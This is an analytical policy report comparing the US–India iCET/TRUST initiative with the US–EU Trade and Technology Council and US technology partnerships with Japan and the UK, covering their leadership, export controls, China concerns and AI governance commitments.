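# iCET and TRUST compared with the US–EU Trade and Technology Council and other US technology dialogues

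## The four partnerships and why they were created

The US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) is a framework for cooperation between the two governments on semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI), space, defence and other advanced technologies. President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it in May 2022, and President Donald Trump and Modi renamed it TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) in February 2025. The United States made several similar arrangements with other friendly governments in the same period. The best known of these is the US–EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which dates from 2021. Japan has had a comparable partnership with the United States since 2021 and the United Kingdom has had one since 2023. Both countries signed further technology deals with the Trump administration in autumn 2025.

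The four overlap a good deal in the technologies they cover. They differ more in the problem that each had to solve.

### What a technology dialogue can do

A bilateral technology dialogue is a regular series of meetings in which two governments try to coordinate their policies on technologies that matter to both the economy and security. Many of these technologies are "dual-use", meaning that a phone company or an army could use the same chip or satellite part. Governments therefore restrict who may buy them, pay firms to make them at home and compete over technical standards. National authorities still make these decisions, and a dialogue only gives them a reason and a deadline to take the other side into account.

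Export licences are the clearest case. A US firm needs permission to sell a controlled item abroad, from the Commerce Department for most commercial and dual-use goods and from the State Department for arms. In *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024) report that US licensing officials travelled to Bengaluru in April 2023 to explain the rules to about fifty Indian companies, and that the two governments opened a Strategic Trade Dialogue on export controls that June. They say some Indian entrepreneurs then got licences in three to four months, instead of the usual year or more. Chaudhuri and Bhandari, both then at the think tank Carnegie India, hosted many of the meetings they describe and don't say how many licences came faster, so this claim rests more on their testimony than on data.

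The dialogues also cover subsidies, standards and research. In March 2023 the US and Indian commerce ministries signed a memorandum meant to coordinate their incentive programmes for chipmakers. Members of a TTC working group shared information about technical proposals before international standards bodies took them up. The US National Science Foundation signed an arrangement with Indian science agencies for joint work on AI, quantum technologies and wireless networks.

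Hardly any of this takes the form of a treaty. In *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Schneider-Petsinger (2022) explains that the TTC was attractive because it needed no negotiating mandate or ratification, so officials could start at once and change course when they liked. This also left legislators with less to scrutinise. However, neither side can enforce anything, and officials find it hard to trade a concession in one field for a gain in another. Success is also hard to judge without a signed text.

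iCET puzzled people for the same reason. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?* (2023), journalists in both countries kept asking what the deal was, and former officials who had negotiated the US–India nuclear agreement of 2008 found iCET less significant by comparison. There was no single deal. iCET had eight to ten streams of work, each with its own bargains to strike between ministries, firms or universities.

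A table in *Select high-level science and technology agreements* (Chandranathan, 2024) suggests how common loose arrangements have become. It covers US arrangements with six Asian and Pacific partners since January 2021, and its criteria allow both binding treaties and high-level non-binding arrangements. None of the 23 entries is labelled a "treaty", and most are partnerships, dialogues or memoranda. Only two are labelled "agreements", including iCET, though the label overstates how formal iCET is.

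### The four partnerships

**iCET and TRUST.** The US and Indian national security advisors, who advise their heads of government on security and coordinate the ministries, led the first iCET meeting in Washington on 31 January 2023. Some sources date iCET from its announcement and others from this meeting. The White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025) puts the launch in 2022. The fact sheet from the first meeting, the White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023), has sections on research (including AI and quantum technologies), defence, semiconductors, space, technical talent and telecommunications.

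TRUST dates from the joint statement that Trump and Modi issued on 13 February 2025. Its clearer additions to iCET are energy, the active ingredients of medicines, a wider programme on minerals such as lithium, and a roadmap for building US-origin AI infrastructure in India. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser presents TRUST as an evolved form of iCET and lists critical minerals, biotechnology, energy and space as new domains, which overstates the change. iCET's 2023 fact sheet already had a section on space and marked biotechnology and rare earth processing for future work.

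**The Trade and Technology Council.** The EU proposed the council in December 2020. Biden and the presidents of the European Commission and the European Council launched it at their summit in June 2021 (White House, *U.S.-EU Establish Common Principles to Update the Rules*, 2021), and it first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September. The White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) gives the council two aims: to coordinate approaches to global technology, economic and trade issues, and to deepen transatlantic trade. Both sides remained free to regulate as they wished. Several of the council's ten working groups, such as those on AI standards, semiconductors and export controls, have counterparts in iCET. The council also covered online platforms, data governance, investment screening, labour rights and climate technology, but it had no group for space or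 joint arms production, two of iCET's main concerns.

President Biden and Prime Minister Suga Yoshihide launched the US–Japan Competitiveness and Resilience (CoRe) Partnership on 16 April 2021, during Suga's visit to Washington. Its three strands were innovation, health security after COVID-19, and climate and clean energy. The White House's *U.S.-Japan Competitiveness and Resilience (CoRe) Partnership* (2021) lists 5G and 6G networks, semiconductor supply chains, AI, quantum science, biotechnology and space among its fields. Unusually for such a document, it also attaches funding to one field, with $2.5 billion from the United States and $2 billion from Japan for secure networks and advanced communications. A year later the two governments pledged to broaden the work through a new Economic Policy Consultative Committee, according to the White House's *The U.S.-Japan Competitiveness and Resilience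 (CoRe) Partnership* (2022).

In October 2025, the Trump administration signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea, which are non-binding memoranda on science and technology. The news report *US signs collaboration agreements with Japan and South Korea* lists the fields they cover as AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology, space and 6G, which is similar to the innovation strand of CoRe.

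US President Joe Biden and UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the Atlantic Declaration in Washington in June 2023. It was a broad economic programme covering critical technologies, economic security and supply chains, digital policy, clean energy, and cooperation in defence, health security and space. In September 2025, the UK became the first country to sign a Technology Prosperity Deal. Its deal focused mainly on AI, civil nuclear energy and quantum technologies. The British and Japanese deals were new memoranda, whereas TRUST continued iCET's agenda under a new name.

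### Different starting points

US law reflected some suspicion of India before iCET. India has no defence treaty with the United States and has long bought arms from Russia. In the late 1990s about 300 Indian companies were on the Entity List, a US Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. Indian officials told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that exemptions and lighter regulation were a major objective when they conceived iCET. India's National Security Council Secretariat, which coordinates security policy, had already surveyed Indian stakeholders on the subject in 2021 and 2022.

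Yet by the time iCET began, many of the formal barriers had come down. In 2018 the Commerce Department gave India STA-1, a licence exception that otherwise went to 36 US allies, and by 2024 fewer than ten Indian companies were on the Entity List. Less than 0.5 per cent of US exports to India needed a licence under the commercial rules. The department refused only 500 to 800 of the more than 40,000 applications it received each year from all countries, and the pattern for India was similar. Indian buyers used STA-1 for only $7.7 million of trade in 2022, compared with $1.3 billion for other countries. These figures, all from Chaudhuri and Bhandari, suggest that delay, paperwork and unfamiliarity held back commercial trade more than refusals did. An application under the arms rules can run to 800 pages, and start-ups, unlike large firms, cannot hand that work to lawyers in Washington.

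Cooperation on arms was more difficult. Indian business leaders wanted a blanket waiver from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on military technology, but US agencies made clear that India would not get one. In May 2024 the United States announced an exemption of that kind for Australia and the UK, its partners in the AUKUS submarine pact. It handled Indian projects case by case. At the first iCET meeting, the United States promised a quick review of General Electric's application to make jet engines in India with an Indian partner, and Congress let the project go ahead in 2023. Press reports said India would receive 80 per cent of the technology, up from 58 per cent under terms the governments had discussed a decade earlier. The companies were still negotiating in October 2024.

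Chaudhuri and Bhandari also write that the readout of that first meeting did not mention export controls. The White House fact sheet does not use the phrase, but it covers the subject with both a standing mechanism for regulatory obstacles and a promise to work with Congress to lower barriers to exports of high-performance computing technology.

The EU proposed the Trade and Technology Council after a series of quarrels with Washington. In 2013 the two sides began negotiating a full trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, but after more than three years they had failed to conclude it. Trump's first administration then imposed tariffs and demanded access for American farm goods. According to Echikson and Lilkov's *Transatlantic Trade & Technology*, the Europeans first suggested a trade and technology council to that administration, which ignored the idea. They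 revived it weeks after Biden's election. They wanted a channel that would stay open without the high stakes of a trade negotiation. Some American officials thought this was unambitious.

The TTC was largely preventive. The two sides were to discuss new technologies before either had written rules that would shut out the other's firms. To protect the talks, they kept their worst disputes, over data privacy, competition policy towards technology companies and corporate taxation, on separate tracks. iCET had no real equivalent to this arrangement, because its awkward subject, access to American technology, was India's reason for taking part.

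The partnerships with Japan and the UK extended old military relationships into industry and research, rather than repairing ties or admitting a new partner. The United States has a security treaty with Japan, and the White House's *U.S.-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement* (2021), which launched CoRe, restated the US commitment to defend the country with its full range of capabilities, including nuclear ones. The UK is a NATO ally and a partner in AUKUS.

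US allies also face limits on technology cooperation with the United States, though India's case is extreme. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found wide gaps between the United States and Japan in their capacity to protect classified and sensitive information on dual-use technology. It traced them to the size of US defence and intelligence budgets, differences in law, and Japanese unease about mixing military and commercial research. The gaps limited defence trade and kept Japan out of some sensitive research funded by the US government.

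### The shared concern with China

Rivalry with China partly motivated all four partnerships, though governments varied in how openly they said so in writing. Biden and Suga's joint statement criticised China by name for economic coercion and its maritime claims, but the CoRe fact sheet issued the same day refers only to "trustworthy vendors". The Atlantic Declaration names China and Russia among the authoritarian states that challenge international stability. In Pittsburgh, the US and EU ministers complained of unfair trade practices by "non-market economies". The first iCET fact sheet does not mention China.

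The United States and the EU disagreed about the TTC's purpose. European officials said repeatedly that it must not become a forum for "China-bashing", while American officials, according to Echikson and Lilkov, had pitched it as a tool to counter China. Schneider-Petsinger nevertheless counts a China angle in eight of its ten working groups. The United States and Japan were closer in their aims. The Atlantic Council's *Expanding the US-Japan economic security partnership* says both governments treat economic security as a core part of national security and turned to large-scale industrial policy as competition with China grew.

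India had its own reasons, above all the worsening situation on its contested border with China since 2020. But its priority was factories and technology, while some in Washington asked mainly whether India could help the United States win a technological race. An investment by Micron, an American maker of memory chips, served both aims. In May 2023 Chinese regulators alleged that Micron's products posed serious security risks. That September the company began building a $2.75 billion assembly and testing plant in Gujarat. It had promised up to $825 million, and Indian governments had promised the rest. Chaudhuri and Bhandari doubt that Micron would have come to India without the trouble in China, and they acknowledge that the investment was not a direct result of iCET.

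The emphasis shifted with TRUST. Chaudhuri (2025), in *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?*, reports that US officials took care to present it as strictly bilateral, and that reducing dependence on China remained an explicit aim only for medicine supply chains.

### Who has compared them

Few sources compare these arrangements directly. Chaudhuri and Bhandari come closest in a short passage near the end of their paper, where they ask whether iCET needs a firmer institutional form and consider the TTC, with its ministerial leadership, as one possible model. They see advantages and drawbacks but do not choose. They discuss only structure, not which of the two achieved more.

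Two other comparisons involve the EU–India Trade and Technology Council, which is separate from the US–EU council. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, finds that the EU–India council resembles iCET in concept but differs vastly in operation and eventual impact. It also reports that New Delhi sees its relationship with Washington as the model for the EU to copy. South Asian Voices' *How the US-India iCET Can Drive New Age Technology Diplomacy* likewise compares iCET with the EU–India council.

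Broader surveys have other limits. Chandranathan's table leaves out the EU and the UK and contains no analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares seven US alliances across eight areas of competition with China, but iCET is not an alliance. Other publications propose new arrangements. *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020) set out a framework for technology policy among democracies before any of the four partnerships existed. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, calls for a new type of allied agreement to strengthen joint competitiveness and counter Chinese trade practices.

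Most other authors examine one partnership at a time. Schneider-Petsinger compares the TTC with earlier transatlantic ventures, as do Echikson and Lilkov. Ahuja, a former senior Indian military officer, reviews only iCET in *One Year of India – US iCET* (2024). The *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project and ORF America, also covers only the US–India relationship. It draws on two Track 1.5 dialogues, in which officials meet with company representatives and outside experts.

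A comparison of the four partnerships has to rely on official statements and fact sheets, which governments write partly to promote themselves. Chaudhuri and Bhandari, who spoke to some of the negotiators, acknowledge pressure to "pad" such texts but found nothing false in them.

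## Who runs each partnership, and what difference it makes

The US and Indian national security advisors led iCET. Five senior politicians co-chaired the TTC, and science officials signed the Technology Prosperity Deal with Japan. The choice of leader affected which officials had a reason to follow up on a stalled project, and how senior an official they could raise it with.

| Partnership | Who leads | Who does the work | Meetings | Where a blocked issue goes |
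|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCET | The two national security advisors | Security council staff, with the foreign ministries | Reviews in January 2023 and June 2024 | Security council staff, then the advisors |
| TTC | Three US cabinet members and two EU commissioners | Ten working groups | About twice a year, six in all by April 2024 | The ministers, or separate talks for the largest disputes |
| Technology Prosperity Deal with Japan | The White House science office and Japan's Cabinet Office | Research agencies and ministries | No schedule | No set route |
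| Technology Prosperity Deal with the UK | A planned working group of ministers | Science agencies and departments | Yearly progress talks planned | Presumably the working group |

### How the designs work

iCET had no secretariat. Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, the US and Indian national security advisors, reviewed progress in Washington in January 2023 and in New Delhi in June 2024, and their deputies held a review in between. The staff of the US National Security Council and India's National Security Council Secretariat coordinated the work, with support from the State Department and India's Ministry of External Affairs.

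Chaudhuri and Bhandari describe how companies raised problems at a Track 1.5 dialogue, and national security council staff then pressed the department responsible. In early 2023, for example, most US export control officials were concentrating on China and Russia, and the National Security Council had to push them to spend time on Indian firms. Fact sheets also helped, because anything the two governments wrote into them became policy. Negotiators therefore fought over the wording.

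Deadlines also mattered. In April 2023 a small group of officials and experts met in Delhi to plan INDUS-X, a network of defence start-ups, investors and universities from both countries. Modi was due in Washington in June, so they held weekly calls and launched INDUS-X the day before he travelled. Ordinary departments then took over some of the work. A unit in each country's defence ministry runs INDUS-X, while the US Commerce Department and India's foreign ministry are responsible for the Strategic Trade Dialogue on export controls. Chaudhuri and Bhandari think this dialogue is one of iCET's most important results, partly because both departments have permanent staff who specialise in export controls.

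The TTC was more formal from the start. Biden delegated the American side to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Emily Horne* (2021). Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis, both executive vice-presidents of the European Commission, chaired for the EU. The same five people were in charge at the sixth meeting, in the Belgian city of Leuven in April 2024, as USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) records. (USTR is the trade representative's office.)

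Officials in the ten working groups exchanged information and prepared results, which the ministers reviewed and announced about every six months. Because EU member states issue their own export licences, national representatives sat beside the Commission's officials in the export controls working group, and the member states had to approve its decisions through their ambassadors in Brussels. It was the only group with this arrangement, according to Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025).

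The United States and the EU handled their largest disputes outside the TTC. In August 2022 the United States passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate and energy law whose subsidies many Europeans considered discriminatory. Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen set up a separate task force of senior officials to deal with it, according to Brattberg (2024) in *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, a brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Parallel talks covered steel and aluminium tariffs. Brattberg does not think separate talks are necessarily a flaw, but he asks how well officials connected them to the TTC.

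The Technology Prosperity Deals have much less formal structure. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Onoda Kimi, Japan's science minister, signed the Japanese deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* contains no meeting schedule or procedure for handling disagreements. It covers both research and the protection of sensitive technology, but the White House science office does not grant export licences.

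The British deal goes further on paper. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK government, signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, the two sides say they intend to set up a working group of ministers to choose priorities and oversee projects, and to hold formal talks on progress every year. The group is due within six months of the deal taking effect, but that will happen only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, so there is no deadline for calling a meeting until then.

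### Who has led TRUST since 2025

The US National Security Council kept the leading role when iCET became TRUST, but in June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted reports that the council had lost many of its staff. The national security advisor had also changed, and other departments still had vacancies. Carnegie warned that TRUST would need intense attention from the council to get past bureaucratic delays.

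Marco Rubio is now both national security advisor and secretary of state, according to Asianet Newsable. He met Doval in New Delhi on 24 May 2026. The Indian foreign ministry said they discussed defence, security and strategic technology, including TRUST, along with regional and global issues (News On AIR, *NSA Doval, US Secretary of State Rubio discuss defence, security, strategic technology*, 2026). This sounds more like a general conversation than the kind of formal review that Sullivan and Doval held.

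In October the Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio's India visit* (2026) reported that a National Security Council team would probably visit India to revive technology ties. Rubio met the Indian foreign minister on 20 October, but they mainly discussed energy and defence, according to The New Indian Express' *Energy, defence on table as Rubio meets Jaishankar amid US-India strains* (2026). It is not clear that the two advisors have ever formally reviewed TRUST.

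A more junior official, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has been active in the same fields. In June 2026 he met the top civil servant of India's electronics and IT ministry in Washington and discussed chips, AI adoption and critical minerals, according to IANS's *India, US discuss deeper cooperation in semiconductors, AI and critical minerals* (2026). He arrived in New Delhi on 6 December, according to IANS's *Top US economic diplomat Helberg in New Delhi* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026) had announced that the trip was meant to advance Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries for securing AI and semiconductor supply chains. The State Department runs Pax Silica, so India now has a second American channel for much of what TRUST covers.

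### The case for leadership from the top

A chip plant or an arms sale needs decisions from several ministries, and an official who works closely with the head of government can press all of them. Chaudhuri and Bhandari argue that putting the two security councils in charge probably helped clear bottlenecks faster. Two of their cases show how this might work.

One example is Micron's $2.75 billion plant in Gujarat. India made three decisions that helped the company. It extended its chip subsidies, which had favoured fabrication, to assembly and testing. It gave chip and electronics makers an exemption for imported materials and machinery. It also concluded an advance pricing agreement with Micron, which settles how the tax authorities will treat the company's international transactions and so reduces the risk of a later audit. The agreement took less than six months, while comparable ones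 take up to six years. Chaudhuri and Bhandari credit coordination between the two security councils, long hours at the agency that runs India's chip subsidies, and monitoring by the Prime Minister's Office.

India made all three decisions, though. Modi's office wanted the plant and could have pushed the tax authorities without an initiative with Washington. Chaudhuri and Bhandari acknowledge that several experts give iCET little credit for the Micron plant, and they think it is almost impossible to prove whose success it was. They still believe that better relations between the two governments led to the tax agreement.

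The American side had more to do in the other case, India's purchase of 31 MQ-9B drones from General Atomics. The idea dates from 2016 or earlier. India's Defence Acquisition Council accepted the need for the drones on 15 June 2023, a week before Modi met Biden in Washington, and India sent its formal request in late August or early September. An alleged assassination plot on US soil, purportedly sanctioned by someone in the Indian security forces, then complicated the sale, and members of Congress questioned the administration for months. Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, approved the sale in February 2024. Disagreements over price, technology transfer and the share of work for Indian firms further delayed the deal, and the governments signed it on 15 October 2024.

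The timing fits the argument, since the purchase had made little headway for about seven years before the two governments finished it within sixteen months, despite a serious quarrel. Chaudhuri and Bhandari are convinced that the security councils were critical in reviving it. But when they list what helped, they give most weight to the foreign ministry and the State Department, which have much deeper experience of such work. Their account therefore supports the case for political backing from the top more clearly than the case for leadership by security advisors.

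### How far the evidence goes

Chaudhuri and Bhandari watched iCET from close up and compare their method to the "participant observation" of anthropologists, although elsewhere they call themselves outside observers. They judged progress mainly against a June 2023 joint statement and later fact sheets, so the governments in effect set the standard they were judged by. Both men already thought well of the initiative. *India and the United States' Good Bet* (Bhandari, Singh and Chaudhuri 2023) had called iCET the best structured bet between the two countries.

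Many of the projects they discuss are older than iCET. They acknowledge that they cannot judge whether these would have moved forward without it, which is the main gap in their analysis. A senior official did tell them that India would not have joined the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, without iCET. This testimony is useful, but officials have an obvious reason to praise their own government's initiative.

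In April 2025, the Carnegie Endowment judged that iCET had achieved more in semiconductors, defence, space and talks on export controls than in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. The same two advisors oversaw all of iCET, so seniority alone can't explain the difference. The Micron and drone projects each involved a willing company and a list of pending government decisions, whereas biotechnology had scattered research projects and no organisation to connect them. This suggests that security advisors are good at speeding up decisions that somebody is already waiting for, and less good at starting work from scratch.

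Pressure from senior officials also did not remove every obstacle. After the first iCET meeting, industry bodies in both countries assessed India's chip industry. The State Department later required a second assessment before either country could use a new semiconductor fund, a requirement that Chaudhuri and Bhandari found disappointing. The jet engine project with General Electric was still unsigned more than a year after Washington cleared it.

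### Dependence on individuals, and three ways to reform iCET

Chaudhuri and Bhandari concede that a loose framework depends heavily on the people who run it. Officials can move quickly and try unusual solutions because few rules bind them. But when they leave, their successors may not care about the project, and neither bureaucracy always rewards this kind of work. A secretariat or a fixed structure would protect iCET from staff changes, but Chaudhuri and Bhandari fear it would also take away the speed that had produced results.

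They offer three options. The mildest is to give the State Department and India's foreign ministry a formal share in the leadership, since iCET already relied on their staff and experience. Another is to have several ministries run iCET together, as the TTC does. On the Indian side these would be the foreign, commerce and electronics ministries, along with the National Security Council Secretariat. More ministries would then have a stake in iCET's success, but the added bureaucracy could overwhelm the few officials who push for change. The most radical option is to treat iCET as a temporary incubator that has served its purpose and design something new, perhaps with other countries.

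Rubio now heads the State Department and advises the president on security, which gives the American side something like the mildest option. But this arrangement also depends on one person, and it will end when he gives up either job.

### What the TTC achieved with ministers in charge

The TTC had the regular meetings and broad ownership that iCET lacked, but critics still thought it achieved little. Barfield (2024) reported in *The Trade and Technology Council*, a February post for the American Enterprise Institute, that industry and civil society complained the TTC was "long on plans and short on results". Barfield partly blames its structure, because several senior officials shared the chair on each side and long gaps between meetings made it hard to keep up with events. The US and EU acted separately on the questions that most divided them, such as green subsidies and rules for online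 platforms.

What officials did between meetings seems more important than how long the gaps were. The TTC's ministers met about every six months, while Sullivan and Doval went almost seventeen months between their formal reviews. Institut Montaigne, which interviewed participants in Brussels, found that European specialists in climate and industry often faced American generalists, many of them from the State Department. The TTC also had no power to conclude binding agreements. Its frequent summits created pressure to show results, some of which were cosmetic.

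Chaudhuri and Bhandari take nearly the opposite view, seeing summits as one of iCET's strengths. The two views can be reconciled, because a summit can hurry a ministry into signing a drone contract but does little to help regulators agree on how to measure the carbon footprint of steel. The TTC made no real progress on that task.

Companies also had different roles in the two partnerships. Indian and American firms brought their own problems to iCET's Track 1.5 dialogues. In the TTC, according to Brattberg, many people in industry and civil society felt they had no real chance to contribute and gradually lost interest. This difference in involvement may explain as much of the difference in results as the rank of the people in charge.

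The best evidence for the TTC comes from export controls. Officials in Brussels told Institut Montaigne that before the TTC, cooperation with Washington amounted to little more than coffee on the sidelines of meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, five months after the Pittsburgh meeting, American and European officials used their new contacts to coordinate sanctions and restrictions on dual-use exports. They also worked together to add items to the Wassenaar control list, including military applications of marine toxins.

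Even Barfield agrees that the TTC played an important part in the response to Russia, which makes the claim more credible than praise from participants alone. It is still hard to know how much the TTC added, because a war in Europe would have brought the allies together in some form anyway. Cooperation was also easier against Russia than against China. To restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, the United States reached an agreement in 2023 with Japan and the Netherlands rather than with the EU as a whole.

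Investment screening, in which governments check foreign takeovers for security risks, is a less visible success. The EU's rules had applied for less than a year when the TTC first met, and the Commission learned from regular exchanges with experienced American regulators. It also arranged its own meetings with member states shortly before the transatlantic ones to use the momentum. *The Fifth Ministerial of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise identifies export controls and investment screening as the areas of closest cooperation. It criticizes the TTC for repeatedly failing to produce concrete and binding outcomes, but describes the channel it gave ordinary staff as valuable.

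The same kind of technical work produced some smaller results. The two sides adopted a common standard for charging electric trucks and buses. They also set up an early warning system for disruptions in the chip supply chain, which helped monitor gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. One European official told Institut Montaigne that the Commission had learned more about the supply chain from the United States than from Europe's own companies, because American law can force firms to share such information.

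None of these authors compares the two records in detail, but the records suggest that iCET's security advisors were better at finishing individual deals, while the TTC's working groups were better at getting regulators into the habit of cooperating. Neither design could overcome firm political resistance in Washington. Indian firms did not get their blanket waiver from US arms rules, and the Europeans did not conclude a critical minerals agreement that would have eased their objections to the Inflation Reduction Act.

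### India's other partnerships

India uses both models with other partners. Ministers lead its Trade and Technology Council with the EU, while the Indian and British national security advisors lead the India–UK Technology and Security Initiative, announced in July 2024. Chaudhuri and Bhandari call the India–UK initiative arguably the only other arrangement designed similarly to iCET. They believed at least three more countries had asked India for something like it. The United States and India also added a three-way technology dialogue with South Korea under iCET, and it first met in Seoul in March 2024.

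## What each partnership does about AI governance

All four partnerships cover AI, but the governments have promised quite different things. The United States and the EU mainly worked on shared principles and definitions. American and British officials tested new models together in 2024. The 2025 deals with the UK and Japan focus more on research and exports, and the AI part of TRUST is mostly about building data centres in India.

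| Partnership | Main promises on AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| iCET | Cooperation on trustworthy AI, and $2 million in grants for AI and quantum technologies | Little beyond Track 1.5 meetings |
| TRUST | A roadmap for US-origin AI infrastructure in India, with milestones expected by the end of 2025 | Preparations in early 2025 |
| TTC | A joint roadmap on trustworthy AI, a code of conduct, and a dialogue between AI offices | Three expert groups and a list of 65 terms; the code moved to the G7 |
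| Japan | Joint research, AI exports, shared standards, and a "refocused" partnership between AI institutes | A comparison of the two countries' AI guidelines in 2024, and joint research teams in 2026 |
| UK | Joint research, shared computing, AI exports, and staff exchanges between AI institutes | Joint tests of two models in 2024, before the deal |

### Shared principles and vocabulary

The TTC did the most work on principles, because the United States and the EU were moving towards different rules. The EU was writing its AI Act, which places binding duties on companies according to how risky a system is, while the United States relied mostly on voluntary guidance. As a result, a company selling in both markets could face two definitions of the same problem and two ways of measuring it.

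In December 2022 the United States and the EU published a Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management, which aimed to make their risk-management methods compatible without changing their laws. By the fourth ministerial meeting, in May 2023, they had set up three expert groups and agreed on a list of 65 AI terms, according to CSIS. The groups covered terminology, technical standards and risk monitoring.

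CSIS credits the list with improving cooperation on AI regulation but gives no example of a regulator using it. The list is easy to overrate because it is not binding, and European courts will apply the AI Act's definitions even if the TTC's experts agreed on different ones. Still, a glossary is a sensible first step for engineers who have to write standards together, and iCET did not produce one.

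In May 2023 the ministers also took up a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, which European officials wanted in place for the years before the AI Act applied. The work soon moved to the G7, which agreed on a code for developers of advanced AI that October. The TTC deserves some credit for this, though it is hard to say how much, since Japan was already leading a G7 process on AI that year. The move brought Japan and the UK into the same code as the United States and the EU, but it did not include India, which is not a G7 member.

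Biden and Modi used similar language in June 2023, when they promised to cooperate on trustworthy AI. Carnegie's analysts later found that little had followed apart from Track 1.5 meetings. The governments do not seem to have settled what they wanted to do. In February 2024, a year after the first iCET meeting, *Advancing the India-U.S. Partnership on AI* (Mohanty and Singh, 2024) was still suggesting five areas in which the two countries could work together. The essay, written for Carnegie India, grew out of discussions at a summit that the think tank hosted with the Indian foreign ministry.

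Two years later, two think tanks, the Special Competitive Studies Project and ORF America, again proposed an agenda. They had brought together more than 120 experts over four days in Washington and Delhi, and they hoped to influence the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. Neither government had promised to carry out their recommendations.

### Testing models and setting standards

Joint testing requires more from governments than agreeing on shared principles does. Both governments need specialists who can test AI models for dangerous abilities, and companies have to give them access, ideally before releasing the models.

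In April 2024 the US Commerce Department and the British technology ministry signed a memorandum under which their new AI safety institutes would develop tests together and exchange staff. Later that year the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. They tested the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. These tests are the most concrete AI governance to come out of any of these relationships, but they came from an agreement between two specialist bodies rather than through the Atlantic Declaration.

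The White House's 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* keeps the link between the institutes. It commits them, at least in intention, to "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities", exchanging staff, and working on best practice in standards and metrology, the science of measurement. Metrology matters because two laboratories can test the same model and get different results if they ask the questions differently or score the answers by different rules.

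In 2024, as a first step in Japan's cooperation with the United States, its AI Safety Institute worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to compare Japan's AI guidelines for business with the American framework for managing AI risk. This comparison is more like the TTC's list of terms than the British tests. A company that already follows one country's guidance can use it to see which parts of the other's it has covered.

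In October 2025 the United States and Japan agreed on "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between their institutes. The White House's summary, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), describes the new focus as metrology and standards. The signed text, from the Cabinet Office of Japan, also includes a better understanding of advanced models and of applications in particular industries, though it gives the purpose as driving "continued AI adoption". The institutes could run many of the same tests to promote adoption as they would to look for dangers, but they would probably choose different models and publish different results.

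Under the Japanese deal, the two sides also compare their guidelines for developing and adopting AI, with the goal of harmonising practices where they can. The TTC attempted something similar with its 2022 roadmap. Harmonising may be easier with Japan, which has relied largely on guidance for companies, than with the EU, which has binding law.

The EU and the United States were slower to connect their AI offices. At the Leuven meeting in April 2024, the new European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute agreed to start a dialogue on scientific questions such as benchmarks and possible risks. They promised to exchange information, a much smaller commitment than testing a model together. Leuven was the last ministerial meeting before the US administration changed, so the dialogue had little time to develop.

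India had no AI safety institute for almost all of the time iCET existed. The government announced one at the end of January 2025, two weeks before Trump and Modi replaced iCET with TRUST. The page on TRUST from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser does not mention the institute, a partnership with its American counterpart or model testing.

### Research money and computing power

The June 2023 commitments under iCET included a $2 million grant programme for AI and quantum technologies combined. That could support a few small projects but could not pay for the computing that a serious AI research programme needs.

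The British and Japanese deals list more research, but both state that they don't commit either side to spend funds. Under the British deal, science agencies intend to run joint programmes using AI in areas such as cancer, rare diseases and fusion energy. NASA and the UK Space Agency are to develop AI models for space, including for missions to the Moon and Mars. Researchers would get computing time through existing public schemes, the US National AI Research Resource and its British equivalent. The US later suspended the British deal.

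More has happened with Japan, but most of it is science that may use AI and has little to do with how governments should control AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026), a fact sheet from March, announced work on new computing architectures by Argonne National Laboratory, the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and the companies Fujitsu and NVIDIA. In June the two governments announced a $1 billion partnership under the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for using AI in science, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026) reports that by October eleven joint teams, involving 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese research institutions, had started work on subjects including fusion, advanced materials and particle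 physics.

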